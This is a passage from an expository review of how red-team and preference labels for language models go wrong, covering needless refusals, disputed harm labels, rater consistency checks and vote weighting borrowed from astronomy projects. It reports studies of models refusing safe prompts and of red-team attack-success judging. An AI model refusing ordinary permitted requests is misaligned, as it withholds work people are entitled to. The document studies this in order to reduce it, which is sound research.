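A developer whose model refuses too much should therefore consider other causes before blaming the red-teamers. One possible cause is the wording of the training examples. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the sentence that declines a request contributes to needless refusals, and training only on the reasons for declining reduces them and rarely makes the model less safe. The measurement may also overcount refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in confused answers. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people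 checked 500 responses that an AI judge had classed as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer.

Whatever the cause of needless refusals, a developer can also train the model on safe prompts that look harmful. *FalseReject* (2025) provides about 16,000 of them, and training on them reduced needless refusals. Testing the model on a separate set of such prompts after each round of red-teaming is also useful, because a model that refuses everything would look perfect if the developer counted only successful attacks.

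### Harm that red-teamers miss

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used software to look for labeling errors by comparing each label with the labels on similar texts. In a dataset built from Ganguli and colleagues' conversations, the software flagged 12.4% of labels as likely errors. It also estimated that 17.4% of the harmless items were labeled harmful and 18.7% of the harmful items were labeled harmless.

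Those estimates probably exaggerate the red-teamers' mistakes, because Zhu and colleagues split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. In one flagged example, a person asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help they need. The exchange is harmless, but it was labeled "harmful" because the whole conversation was. When Zhu and colleagues kept Anthropic's preference pairs intact, the software flagged 5.4% of them.

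The label also depends on the threshold. Zhu and colleagues counted a success rating of 2 out of 4 as harmful, whereas Ganguli and colleagues counted only a 3 or 4 as a success when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. A conversation rated 2 can therefore get opposite labels without anyone having made a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues warn that a model may become harmful if it learns from unsafe conversations labelled "safe", but they did not test this. They trained classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and found that correcting the labels made the classifiers better at recognising harm. For example, a Llama 2 model that had to pick the more harmful of two conversations improved from 70.2% to 72.2% accuracy on test pairs whose original label the software accepted.

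Chehbouni and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question either. After training on the red-team data, their models still failed to refuse 37% to 56% of the unsafe prompts. Harm that workers missed when labeling may have contributed, but the models were also small, and many of the preferred responses were harmful even when the worker had chosen correctly.

A developer with a set of trusted labels could test both links by changing some harmless labels to harmful in one copy of the data, and some harmful labels to harmless in another. Comparing models trained on each copy with a model trained on the original would show how much each kind of mistake affects refusals of safe requests and compliance with dangerous ones.

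### What counts as a harmful answer?

A developer cannot count over-reports or under-reports without first defining harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others relied on an earlier definition or left an automated evaluator to decide whether an attack succeeded.

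Wan and colleagues tested how much this matters by running eight such evaluators on identical responses from two of Meta's Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of the responses using written criteria and found 48 harmful. The table shows four of the eight evaluators.

| Evaluator | Llama 2 responses judged harmful | Llama 3 responses judged harmful | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
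|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Teams using the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation would reach opposite conclusions, with only the HarmBench team finding Llama 3 the safer model. The human labels show little difference between the two models. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant.

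Both evaluators' mistakes followed patterns. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 harmful Llama 3 responses, 14 of which answered requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and it checks only the response, not the request. It flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

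All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 89% of the responses, but most of those were easy cases. The other 112 responses included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had judged harmful. An audit of human red-teamers could mislead in the same way, because high overall agreement may come almost entirely from obvious refusals. It is better to report agreement separately for the responses that at least one person called harmful.

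The human labels come from one person, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. But they show why a developer needs written criteria before deciding which red-teamers are wrong.

### Separating compliance from likely harm

Wan and colleagues distinguish whether a model fulfilled a request from whether its output could cause harm, two questions that evaluators often merge. One model in their study agreed to a request for bomb-making instructions but then gave a recipe for a sauce. Another answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. An evaluator that looks only for refusals would count both responses as successful attacks, although neither could plausibly hurt anyone.

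Under their criteria, the weight given to each of the two questions depends on how severe the request is. For weapons or hacking, a response counts as harmful if it provides steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not fully work. For fake news or insults, the content must plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke does not count. Another developer might choose different criteria, but red-teamers need to know which criteria apply.

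A feedback form can ask the two questions separately and use the answers as follows.

| Did the model comply? | Could the output cause harm? | What to do with the response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Record a successful attack and train against the response |
| Yes | No | Do not record an attack, and do not train the model to refuse |
| No | Yes | Look for the harmful part, such as an insult in a refusal |
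| No | No | Check whether the request was harmless and deserved an answer |

The form should also ask whether either response was acceptable. If both were harmful, the label shows only which was worse, and someone can write a better response for the model to learn from. Bai and colleagues recommend that anyone training a harmless model ask workers to choose the better response, not the worse one, so that the data also shows what the model should do.

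Written rules need examples of difficult cases. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind project, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave each red-teamer a specific safety-policy rule to make the model break. Other raters then judged whether the model had broken it. They still disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rule, and about who was to blame when the red-teamer had told the model to adopt a prejudiced viewpoint. A developer can answer these questions in the instructions once they come up. The instructions should also tell raters to judge the content and not its phrasing, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports swings of 100 points in harm ratings when the same dangerous content was reworded.

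### Asking someone else to judge success

Red-teamers are poorly placed to judge their own success. They know what they were trying to achieve, may read more into an answer than is there, and sometimes earn a reward for succeeding.

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the attempts on the same five-point scale the original workers had used. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa among all four raters was 0.32, or 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. Leaving out the original worker raised the yes-or-no figure to 0.55. The original workers therefore judged somewhat differently from the reviewers, though the figures do not show whether they claimed too many successes or too few.

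A public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 suggests that red-teamers claim too many successes. Contestants submitted a conversation when they believed they had completed a challenge. According to the organisers' data in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, judges accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, or 42%. (The organisers' slides give a rate of 45.39%, which does not match those counts.) Points and prizes were at stake, so some people may have submitted conversations they had doubts about. Many of the challenges, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake, were also not about harm. The 42% is therefore weak evidence of how often a paid red-teamer is right, but it is a good reason not to train on unchecked claims.

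False reports become a larger share of the total as a model becomes safer. Let $h$ be the fraction of conversations that contain harm, $m$ the fraction of harmful conversations that the red-teamer misses, and $f$ the fraction of harmless ones that the red-teamer wrongly reports. The share of reports that are correct is

$$\frac{h(1-m)}{h(1-m) + (1-h)f}$$

Suppose a red-teamer misses 30% of harmful conversations and wrongly reports 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 conversations are harmful, the red-teamer makes 70 correct reports and 45 false ones, so 61% of the reports are right. If safety training reduces the harmful conversations to 10 in 1,000, the same red-teamer makes 7 correct reports and about 50 false ones, so only 12% are right. A developer who kept training on these reports would mostly be teaching the model to avoid harmless answers.

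There are few reports, so a reviewer can check every one with fairly little effort. But checking reports cannot reveal harm that the red-teamer missed. In the first example, 30 of the 885 conversations that the red-teamer did not report were harmful, or about one in 30. The reviewer therefore also needs to read a random sample of the attempts that red-teamers marked as failures.

In STAR, two people who had not made the attack rated each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave their own rating and reasons. These arbitrators usually weighed the arguments instead of simply taking a side. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings, so a developer could later see whether a dispute came from an unclear rule, a missed fact or a difference in values.

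### Sending items to people who can judge them

A second reviewer will not help if neither reviewer understands the answer. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their crowd workers could judge technical responses, such as instructions for making a bomb or an illegal drug. A worker who doesn't know about weapons or chemistry may accept confident nonsense as dangerous, or miss a working method because it looks dull. Most workers lack this knowledge, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations and letting workers flag attempts that need an expert.

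Even a well-educated reviewer has gaps in knowledge. Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history. A developer should therefore assign items to reviewers by subject, not send every difficult one to the same senior reviewer.

STAR assigned medical conversations to medical professionals and conversations about public affairs to professional fact-checkers. It also treated personal experience as a kind of expertise. If an attack tried to make the model insult a particular group, people from that group usually judged the conversation. Weidinger and colleagues also asked some people outside the group to judge such conversations, so that they could compare the two groups' judgments.

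People from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper gives 39% in a table but 30% in the text, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap was clearest for hate speech (50% compared with 41%) and was not statistically significant for stereotypes. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a prejudiced statement by the red-teamer.

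The higher rate does not prove that members of the group were right, because there was no answer key. They may have caught insults that outsiders missed, or applied a stricter standard. The whole procedure also did not produce unusually high agreement. On a measure similar to kappa, STAR's raters scored 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 on a yes-or-no question. These scores are close to Ganguli and colleagues' yes-or-no figures, although the models and tasks differed. Weidinger and colleagues did not train a model on the judgments, so they could not show that matching raters to topics reduces needless refusal or missed harm.

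Matching can also be hard on the people involved. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a model produce harmful content. They found the work mentally and emotionally taxing, and one asked to stop early. STAR found no significant difference in success between attackers who belonged to the targeted group and those who did not. A developer could therefore have other people do the attacking and ask members of the group only to judge the finished conversations, with regular breaks and the right to skip any they do not want to read.

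## Telling a mistake from a disagreement

Raters who choose different responses can both be right. One may want a short answer and the other a thorough one, or they may have read a vague prompt in two sensible ways. But a disagreement can also come from a slip, a guess or a false belief, and the labels look the same in every case. A developer who treats every disagreement as a matter of opinion therefore trains the model on mistakes, but treating them all as errors deletes real preferences.

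### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) studies two collections of preference pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Raters favoured opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

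The researchers read samples of these split pairs and sorted the causes into ten types in four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
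| Style | Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, nonsense and other faults | 14% | 24% |

One vague prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and concluded that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, not rater error.

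The table is better evidence of how the responses differed than of why raters chose as they did, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the raters. A rater may choose the longer of two responses because they like detail or because they take length as a sign of care. The first reason is a taste and the second is a mistake, but both would count as a disagreement about length.

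### Four checks for a split item

A developer can sort most split items by asking the following questions in order.

| Question | Answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone look up or test the answer? | Yes | Correct the wrong labels |
| Did the raters understand the question in the same way? | No | Rewrite the instructions and collect new labels |
| Does each rater give the same answer again weeks later? | No | Discard the labels or give them less weight |
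| Does the answer survive a change of wording or order? | No | Fix the question or the screen, and discard labels that depended on it |
| Do the raters still differ after all this? | Yes | Keep both views |

The third and fourth checks come from survey research. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) adapt them to preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Few developers have the resources to run these two checks on every item, but they can run them on a sample of each kind and apply the results to the rest.

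### Checking the answer and asking for reasons

When raters disagree about both fact and taste, the developer can ask about each separately. For example, a pharmacist can settle whether a dose is right, while raters may still reasonably disagree about whether the tone is kind.

When there is no source to check a label against, a developer can ask whether raters still stand by their own reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues tested this in *VariErr NLI* (2024) with four annotators and 500 pairs of sentences. The annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they read everyone's explanations, including their own, with names removed, and marked which ones made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation.

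By this measure, 37.6% of the items contained at least one error. After the researchers removed the errors, the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. These items were a hard test because the researchers took them from a set already known to divide people.

Annotators judged whether a text saying that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents contradicted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator said yes because the text mentioned cents, not dollars. A month later, the same annotator rejected that explanation and accepted someone else's point that the text gave only the lowest price. Two of the other three annotators thought the original explanation made sense, so a majority vote among those three would have kept a label that the original annotator had withdrawn.

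The method is slow. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, or roughly five minutes per item. Annotators may also give up a sound minority view after reading three explanations against it, although hiding the names probably reduces the pressure to do so.

### Raters who consistently misread the question

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean comforting, and a third may look for advice the user can act on. These raters could agree completely about what makes a good answer and still choose different responses, because each interprets "helpful" differently.

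Testing whether raters repeat their answers will not reveal that they misunderstood the instructions. A careful worker who got the instructions for Anthropic's early red-teaming task backwards would reverse every label but still pass every consistency check, making the same choice a month later, with the prompt reworded, or with the responses swapped. The developer therefore has to find out how raters understand the question before measuring their consistency.

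Agreement between raters does not rule out a misreading either. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected people's reasons for their labels in a similar sentence task and found that in about 13% of the data, people gave the same label but understood the text differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. With enough data, a developer can also look for items on which two groups of raters disagree even though they agree on most others. Such items often contain a word that the groups understand differently.

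Raters can sometimes find the source of a disagreement by discussing it. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks, judging whether a product review was sarcastic and judging whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Small groups with one dissenter discussed each disputed case in writing, and then each member privately chose an answer or marked the case "irresolvable".

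Groups were less likely to reach agreement when their members blamed the disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. In the second task, some workers said that going back to the written definition of "lived in" had settled their disagreement. A developer can use these reasons to choose a response, such as rewriting a vague definition or keeping both labels where the members blame taste. Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence, because some dissenters may simply have given way. Groups agreed more often when one member wrote much more than another.

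When a user's prompt is vague, developers can't rewrite it. But in their instructions, they can still tell raters to assume a particular reading or to prefer a response that asks the user what they meant.

### Whether raters repeat their own judgments

Suppose 100 raters split evenly between response A and response B. Perhaps 50 of them always prefer A and 50 always prefer B, or perhaps nobody has a preference and all 100 are guessing. The labels are the same in both cases, but the developer can tell the cases apart by asking the same raters again a few weeks later. All of them will repeat their answers in the first case, and only about half will in the second.

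This comparison also works for less extreme cases. If every rater has the same probability $p$ of choosing A, and each choice is independent, two different raters agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The same formula gives the probability that a rater agrees with their own earlier answer. So if people differ from one another only because their answers vary at random, they should agree with themselves as often as they agree with others. When they agree with themselves more often, the difference comes from something stable, such as a value, a belief or a personal reading of the question.

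In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) measured both rates. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items in each of four language tasks and labelled them again two weeks later.

| Task | Same answer as another rater | Same answer as their own earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Is this comment offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is this text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
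| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People disagreed with others 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time. By the reasoning above, instability could account for about three-quarters of the disagreement between people. The gap between the two rates was larger for the question about logic than for the question about offence. We would expect the opposite if stable differences came mainly from people's values.

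The study was small, and the researchers picked items that earlier raters had disagreed about. None of the tasks involved comparing chatbot responses. Abercrombie and colleagues also tried to use the two rates to separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. They asked two experts to classify the disputed items, but the experts often disagreed, and their final classifications were not significantly related to either rate. The two rates can therefore measure how much of a disagreement is stable, but not what causes it.

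A changed answer may reflect a new interpretation rather than a mistake. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, in sessions months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but labelled the segments differently. The labels followed much the same sequence, shifted by one step. This looks more like a new interpretation than carelessness, although the evidence comes from a single reader.

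Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items again, in a later session if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is enough only to catch raters who are close to guessing. A rater who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The developer can get a more precise figure by combining all the raters' repeats for one kind of item.

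### Changing the wording and the order

A rater's answer should not depend on details that don't change what a question asks, such as its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking "Is this response helpful?" in one version and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" in another. Adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy would not be a fair test, because it adds a second criterion. Showing each version to different raters adds little cost. Showing both versions to the same raters some days apart shows more directly whether a person's answer changed.

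The developer can test the effect of order by swapping the two responses on the screen in half of the repeats. A rater who chooses the left-hand response both times has not expressed a preference between the responses. If raters change their choice on 15% of ordinary repeats and 25% of swapped ones, the order accounts for the extra ten percentage points.

An answer that changes with the wording may still contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% choice rate corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. They object to training on answers from people who have no preference at all, or on changes in answers that come only from the wording.

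### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the repeat and rewording tests to two public datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants scored up to four responses at a time by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them.

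In this data, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response to the same prompt. They read each case and assigned it to one of four types.

| Type | Cases | Example of one person's scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
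| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The types are the researchers' interpretations, and some cases could fit another type. One person scored an explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, at 89 and then at 15. The researchers classed this as having no real preference, but the explanation was correct and helpful, so the 15 could equally be a mistake.

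The slider may explain some of the swings. People scored several responses together, so a plain greeting could have received a lower score beside a warmer one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise to each person's ratings. People whose scores drift may still rank responses in the same order, so unstable scores do not show that their labels on preference pairs would be unstable.

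The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases do not show how common inconsistency is. In a broader count, 20% of 683 pairs of very similar items had differences of at least 15 points. An appendix that applies the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 pairs reports a figure of 55%.

For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so they used software to find prompts with similar meanings, which produced seven pairs. One researcher judged that three of these pairs made the same request in different words. For those three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%).

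The result varied widely between pairs. Only 5% of people gave such different scores to two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22% for two questions about reverse-engineering software and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One reactor prompt was about ignoring alarms and the other was about suppressing automatic shutdown. A person who knows nothing about reactors might recognise the danger only in the first. Their different scores would then reflect missing knowledge more than a changeable preference. Three pairs are also too few to estimate a general rate.

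### Information or measurement error?

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that differences between raters are rich information that developers should keep. People may disagree sincerely, or an item may have two plausible answers, and reducing an item's labels to one hides this. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) offers some support for this view. Its raters could choose several labels for an item but chose only one 83% of the time, so much of the variation came from people who each gave a clear but different answer.

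Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to study such differences. They found that people with more experience of online abuse rated prompts as more harmful, and more educated people rated them as less harmful. Models also predicted a person's ratings better when they used that person's other judgments. But these effects were small. Prompt content explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact.

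Ghafouri and colleagues used the same 15,000 ratings to argue that many answers are not preferences. The two findings are compatible, because people can really differ in outlook and still answer individual questions inconsistently. The dispute is about how much of the remaining variation is stable, and the PluriHarms data cannot settle it because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Abercrombie and colleagues' figures suggest the unstable share can be large, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues' experiment shows some disagreement remains when people reconsider. Neither study used preference pairs, so a developer needs repeated ratings from their own project to know whether inconsistent answers or real disagreement is the bigger problem.

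### What filtering can remove

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Their appendix suggests a smaller effect, of 11.3%. In simulated panels of five raters, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the raters took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The published figure seems to combine the two, since 28 changes out of 150 is 18.7%.

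The researchers also used "inconsistent" in a special sense. Because no prompts were repeated, they measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random groups of prompts that the same person had rated. But Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and severe prompts, so someone who carefully separates a request for safety advice from a request for methods will look less consistent than someone who gives every mention of self-harm a 95. A filter based on this measure could keep the less careful rater.

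The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Keeping only their ratings would make the data stricter, although nobody has shown that the more lenient raters were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. The filter would therefore have favoured one point of view without singling out an obvious social group. The researchers did not test whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

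Filtering raters by agreement is riskier for minorities. Suppose that 10 of 100 raters recognise a coded insult and always mark it as harmful, and the other 90 see nothing wrong. The chance that a random panel of five has a majority who recognise the insult is less than 1%. If the developer also scores raters by how often they agree with the majority, those ten will look unreliable, and the developer may stop hiring the only raters who can spot the insult. A repeat test would protect them, because they give the same answer every time. Before removing any raters, a developer should compare their answers with those of the raters who would stay, and read the items on which the two groups differ.

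### Training on split items

When raters still differ after all the checks, the usual way of training discards their disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a three-to-two split should produce a score gap of 0.41, but if the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the reward model receives the same label as it would for a unanimous vote.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with eight billion parameters to measure the effect. One model learned to predict the average of raters' scores in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 points when raters agreed, and by 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained with such a model would get nearly as much reward for taking a side on a divisive question as for giving a plainly better answer.

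On MultiPref, keeping every rater's label made a Bradley-Terry model less certain in general, but no better at identifying which pairs would divide people. The average probability it gave to its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where raters agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most raters had called ties.

The researchers then trained models to predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model predicts an average and a variance, and a high variance means raters are likely to disagree. In another, it predicts what share of raters would give each score from 1 to 5. Given one pair of responses that strongly divided raters and one pair they agreed on, the best of these models identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the standard models were right 40% to 49%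 of the time. The new models predicted individual raters' choices about as accurately as the standard ones.

A method with a 65% success rate is too unreliable to sort pairs automatically, but it can help a developer choose which pairs to send to more raters. The developer can then decide how the policy should handle these cases, for example by asking a question when a prompt is vague. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy this way.

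Handing split items to an AI judge does not avoid the decision. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the split MultiPref pairs, almost the same rate as for pairs where people agreed. They also examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a set of real user requests for testing language models. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied and others refused, and WildBench's AI judge always preferred the response that complied.

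## Scoring raters with methods from citizen science

When raters disagree on a question that has a right answer, a developer needs to know whose answers are usually right. Anthropic's early RLHF team made little attempt to find out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that the team banned only a few workers whose data was very poor, and hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as good an investment as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

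Astronomers have worked on this problem for longer than AI researchers have. In citizen science, members of the public do part of the research, usually unpaid. Much like AI raters, they are mostly sincere and mostly untrained. Several astronomy projects have published detailed figures on how effective their checks on contributors' work are.

### How Galaxy Zoo checked its volunteers

Galaxy Zoo asked the public to sort photographs of 893,212 galaxies by shape, and its volunteers reported too many anticlockwise spirals. To join, newcomers had to classify more than 11 of 15 test galaxies correctly, according to Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues in *Galaxy Zoo* (2008). The team chose test galaxies on which its own members agreed. It kept the test easy so that as many people as possible would join, and relied on showing each galaxy to many volunteers.

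The team then weighted the votes, starting everyone at a weight of one. Volunteers who tended to vote with the majority gained weight. The team recounted the votes with the new weights and repeated the process until the weights settled. Few verdicts changed, but more galaxies reached the 80% agreement required for the team's "clean" catalogue. The number of ellipticals in it rose from 184,743 to 219,326. Lintott and colleagues warn that this kind of weighting favours majority opinion, which can be wrong.

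They therefore compared the results with catalogues by professionals. The volunteers and one such catalogue agreed on the direction of spiral arms 99.6% of the time, and a closer look showed that the professional catalogue was wrong in all ten cases where they differed. In a second comparison, professionals had put 1,676 of the 12,534 galaxies that the volunteers called elliptical in another category, although each had at least 80% of the weighted vote. The professionals were more reluctant to call a galaxy with a visible disc elliptical, and the volunteers' instructions had not mentioned discs.

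To look for bias, the team also showed volunteers mirror images, in which a clockwise spiral becomes an anticlockwise one. Volunteers classified more carefully during this test than before, so the team could not fairly compare the new votes with the old ones and instead compared two sets of altered images from the same period. A developer who tests raters by swapping the order of responses should likewise collect the normal and swapped versions at the same time.

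Galaxy Zoo's website at first ranked the ten volunteers who had classified the most galaxies. *Managing the Public to Manage Data* (Darch, 2014) reports that the team dropped the ranking within two months, partly because it rewarded speed over care. Paying raters by the item could have the same effect.

### The Space Warps method

Space Warps, a later project, measured volunteers' skill directly instead of inferring it from agreement with the majority. About 37,000 volunteers searched some 430,000 images for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or galaxy clusters whose gravity bends the light of something behind them into arcs or multiple images (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015, *Space Warps*). The team expected only about 100 lenses.

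It mixed in test images with known answers. Some had a simulated lens added to a real image, and others were real images that experts had checked and found to contain no lens. At first, two in every five images were test images, and the share fell to one in ten as a volunteer gained experience. After each test image, the website told the volunteer whether they had been right.

From these answers, the software built a confusion matrix for each volunteer, which is a table of how often a person gives each answer for each true answer. A developer can do the same with gold items, which are items with a trusted answer mixed into a rater's ordinary work. Suppose a rater's gold items give this matrix:

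| True answer | Rater chooses A | Rater chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 80% | 20% |
| B is better | 30% | 70% |

The rater now judges a new preference pair and chooses A. Before the vote, A and B were equally likely to be better. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.73$$

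A second rater, who is right 90% of the time whichever response is better, chooses B. The 73% becomes the new starting point:

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.73}{0.1 \times 0.73 + 0.9 \times 0.27} \approx 0.23$$

If a third rater, who is right 60% of the time for either answer, chooses A, the probability that A is correct rises only to 31%. A majority vote would choose A by two to one, but the one accurate rater outweighs the other two.

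The calculation is simpler in odds. A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. It takes six raters of the second kind, all agreeing, to outweigh one of the first. A vote from someone who guesses leaves the odds unchanged. Marshall and colleagues point out that a volunteer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the software can reverse their votes. A rater who had misread Anthropic's red-teaming instructions would pass any test of consistency but would stand out at once on gold items. It would be better to correct the misunderstanding than to keep reversing that rater's votes.

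### How much weighting helps

Space Warps found about 90% of its simulated lenses with very few false alarms. Marshall and colleagues then reran the analysis without learning from the known images, treating every volunteer as equally accurate. This version always found fewer than 80% of the simulated lenses, and fewer than 60% in a second round with harder test images. The comparison strongly supports measuring each volunteer's accuracy. However, the team had left out the simulated lenses that were hardest to see, so the 90% probably overstates the share of real lenses the volunteers found.

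Weighting volunteers helped less in other projects. In the Andromeda Project, at least 80 volunteers searched each Hubble Space Telescope image for star clusters. Johnson, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *PHAT Stellar Cluster Survey. II. Andromeda Project Cluster Catalog*, found that weighting reduced the share of wrong entries from 15.2% to 9.8% without losing any more of the clusters that experts had identified. They chose the weighting formula that did best against the experts' catalogue and measured the improvement against the same catalogue, so the gain on new images might be smaller. In Galaxy Zoo 2, about 95% of volunteers kept a full weight, and according to *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021), weighting changed the results only slightly.

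With 80 votes on an image, differences between raters largely average out. Johnson and colleagues expect weighting to matter much more in projects that collect only a few votes per item. Most preference projects collect just one, so there are no other votes to weigh it against, but the rater's matrix still shows how much to trust it. In the example above, one label for A means a 73% chance that A is better, while the same label from the 90% rater would mean a 90% chance.

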